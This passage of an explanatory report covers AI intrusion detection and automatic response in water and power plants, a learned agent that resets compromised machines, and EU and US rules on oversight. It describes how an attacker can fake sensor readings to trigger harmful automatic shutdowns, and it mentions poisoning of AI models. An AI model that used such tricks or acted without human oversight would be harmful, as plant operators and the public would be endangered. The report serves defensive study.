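| Isolate equipment | $10,000 | $20,000 | above 1 in 9 |
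| Shut down | $60,000 | $5,000 | never, at these costs |

With one attack a year and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about one alarm in 1,050 is real. Only logging an alarm has an expected cost of about $950, because of the small chance of a million-dollar loss. Checking a sensor reduces the expected cost to $215. Returning to conventional control would cost about $1,100, slightly more than only logging the alarm, and shutting down at every alarm would cost $63 million a year.

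The check also changes the probability of an attack. Suppose a hand-held meter disagrees with the turbidity sensor, and such a disagreement is 20 times as likely in an attack as in a false alarm. The chance of an attack rises to about 1 in 54, which is high enough to justify returning to conventional control. If staff then find an unexplained remote login, and this evidence is equally strong and independent of the meter reading, the chance rises above 1 in 4 and the waterworks should isolate the equipment.

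These results depend heavily on the estimate of harm. If an attack could do ten times as much damage, for example by making many people ill, the first alarm alone would justify ignoring the suspect input, and shutting down would be the best option once the chance of an attack exceeded one in three.

### Should software respond without asking?

The case for automatic response is strongest where people are too slow, as in a substation, where nobody can confirm an alarm within the few milliseconds available. Slower plants may also come to depend on automatic response if they employ fewer people. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study of AI in American infrastructure, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to displace human labour gradually, leaving fewer opportunities to intervene in real time. OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* argues that attackers using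 AI already find weaknesses and target controllers too quickly for traditional defences to keep up, and calls for more AI-enabled defence in OT. The coalition represents the industry, so it has an interest in this conclusion, though its report also draws on roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure, government and security.

The main objection to an automatic response is that an attacker who can trigger alarms can also trigger the response. Triggering an alarm is much easier than avoiding one, because almost any absurd value will set off a detector, while a stealthy attacker has to choose false readings carefully. Suppose an intruder can alter the waterworks' turbidity signal but can't send commands to its pumps. If the detector shuts the plant down automatically, the intruder can stop the pumps by faking a turbidity reading.

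This also undermines the cost rule, which treats false alarms as accidents with a known rate. An attacker can trigger them when an outage would do the most damage. Such an alarm comes from a real attack, but the attacker wants the severe response, so $R$ for a shutdown has to include the damage from the shutdown itself.

A plant can limit the problem by automating only low-impact, reversible responses, such as switching to a substitute reading. It can also require two independent detectors to agree before software isolates anything. If each has a false-positive rate of 0.1% and makes a decision every 30 seconds, they will raise false alarms together only about once a year. An attacker would also have to trigger both to cause an isolation. But software won't isolate anything if only one detector notices an attack. Detectors that read the same sensors aren't independent, because a single false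 reading could set off both.

Automatic shutdown is much older than AI, since protection relays have long opened circuit breakers without human approval. When a response is needed within seconds, the choice is therefore often between a simple automatic rule and one learned from data. The simple rule is easier to test, but it reacts only to conditions that engineers anticipated.

### An agent that resets live processes

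Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, trained an agent to decide by itself when to intervene. They built a software replica of a small plant with three supervisory computers, two controllers and two water tanks. In their scenario, an attacker breaks into a supervisory computer from the office network, learns how it controls the tanks and then tampers with them.

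The agent can't see the attacker, but every 30 seconds it receives six packet counts, which show how much traffic has passed between the parts of the network and to or from individual machines. It can then do nothing, or it can reset one supervisory computer, one tank process, or everything. A reset reboots the machine and changes its password and network address, which locks the intruder out but can briefly interrupt the plant.

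The agent learned by trial and error to keep its total penalty low. In each 30-second step, it receives 10 penalty points for each tank process the attacker has corrupted. It also receives 1.5 points for each computer the attacker has broken into, or 3.5 if the attacker has learned to control the tanks from that computer. Resetting a computer adds 2 points, resetting a tank process adds 3, and resetting everything adds 12.

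Le and Stadler recorded traffic during 40,000 of these steps, which took 14 days. Measuring how traffic depends on the full state of the plant would have taken about 100 million steps, so they modelled only how it depends on the attacker's latest action. Training the agent in a faster simulation then took about an hour on a laptop processor. The best version keeps 500 guesses about how far the attacker has got and updates them with each new set of counts.

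They tested this version on the replica against three kinds of attacker, with 20 runs of 50 minutes each. One attacker went straight for the tanks, one explored first, and one avoided machines that the agent had recently reset. The agent's costs were close to those of an ideal agent that could see everything the attacker did, though somewhat higher than in the simulation.

In the simulation, the agent also beat a simpler rule much like the one for the waterworks. That rule multiplies the probability of each state by its penalty and resets a machine when the total exceeds the penalty for a reset. It would reset a tank process if the chance of tampering were above 30%, because the penalty is 10 points for tampering and 3 for a reset. But it would never reset a computer that the attacker had only broken into, because the penalty is 1.5 points for the break-in and 2 for a reset. The rule counts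 the harm of only one step, while an intruder left alone does harm in every step. This may partly explain why the learned agent did better.

Every run included an attacker, so these results don't show whether the agent would be useful in a plant that is rarely attacked, where it would have to get through months of ordinary traffic without needless resets. Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, points out that the agent's guesses also rely on a model of the attacker's behavior, which a real defender wouldn't have. None of the three attackers tried to provoke resets. Le and Stadler acknowledge that they didn't account for operational safety, and plan to include it in tests on an industrial testbed.

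The estimates could be useful even if a person made the decisions. Pogorelec suggests a display showing the probability that an intruder has taken over each machine. This display wouldn't require the learned agent. Operators could put that probability into a cost rule.

### Official guidance on AI in OT

The guidance by CISA and ASD's ACSC, written with agencies from six countries, advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. Where AI does change control logic, the guidance recommends safety thresholds or alternative sensors that prompt a person to step in. It also states that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. This would rule out letting the waterworks' alert-sorting agent choose a shutdown, even from a restricted list of actions.

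Operators should keep timestamped logs of the AI's inputs and outputs, and give the AI its own identity in the logs so investigators can tell its actions from those of staff. They should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, and their incident plans should include ways to bypass or replace the AI. A bypass works only if staff can still run the plant without AI, and the agencies warn that relying heavily on AI can erode the skills needed to do so.

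The guidance sets no acceptable false-positive rate, no time limit for a person to respond, and no level of error at which the AI should hand back control. Its few figures come from a fictional example about generator maintenance, which requires only that erroneous alarms be "rare". Omitting these thresholds is reasonable because time limits differ so much between sectors, but it leaves each operator to set them, which is the hardest part.

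The waterworks could base its threshold on the control chart that compares the AI's dose with the reference table. Switching back to the table at every alarm would cause nearly one needless switch a day. Waiting for three alarms in a row would make needless switches rarer but delay the response by ten minutes. The guidance is voluntary, so it doesn't require operators to set thresholds.

### What European law requires

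The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that these include AI meant as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. According to Lewis Silkin, another law firm, protections should address data and model poisoning, inputs that fool the model, model flaws and attacks on confidentiality, where appropriate. The measures must suit the risk, but the article doesn't require a particular detection rate or time to detection. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) finds shortcomings in these provisions and tries to connect their legal terms with machine-learning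 research, which could help the bodies writing technical standards.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure uses above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that these dates are fixed, even if the technical standards are late. A system already in use before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

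Many of the AI systems at a waterworks may fall outside the duty. Under the same regulation, a safety component must be intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and its provider decides what it is intended for. A dosing model sold to save chemicals would probably not qualify, while one sold to keep drinking water safe might. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* reports that draft guidelines from the European Commission also exclude AI used solely for cybersecurity. If the final version keeps this exclusion, Article 15 would not require a detector used only to find intruders to withstand manipulation.

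Article 73 requires the providers of high-risk systems, usually the companies that develop them, to report serious incidents to national authorities. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the starting date as 2 August 2026, which the new regulation didn't postpone. The requirement probably has little effect on infrastructure yet, because the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027.

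The deadline for reporting a serious AI incident is normally 15 days, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. It shortens to 10 days if someone dies and to two days if critical infrastructure is seriously and irreversibly disrupted. The draft guidance would leave most incidents in sectors covered by NIS 2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, to those sectors' own rules.

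Taylor Wessing (2025) says the draft counts a disruption as serious if it creates an imminent threat to life or physical safety. It is irreversible if, for example, someone has to rebuild infrastructure or essential data are lost for good. The outage at the smaller Polish heat plant would not have met this test even if an attack on an AI system had caused it, because staff soon restored the equipment. Attacks that operators catch early would usually go unreported under this category too, so the reports are unlikely to show how well monitors work.

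### NIST's planned profile

In the United States, NIST's guidance is voluntary and creates no equivalent duty. In April 2026, NIST announced a profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure on its *Concept Note* page and invited operators, suppliers and researchers to join a group that will comment on it. No public draft appears to exist yet.

The concept note by Sheh and Stanley, which indicates what the profile may ask for after an alarm, calls for AI that fails safely and degrades gracefully, meaning that it loses performance in a controlled way. It also calls for optimisation systems that alert a human supervisor when this happens, but it sets no thresholds. NIST is further along with a separate profile on AI and cybersecurity in general. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* reports that a preliminary version came out in December 2025 and highlights the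 need for human oversight when AI takes part in cyber defence.
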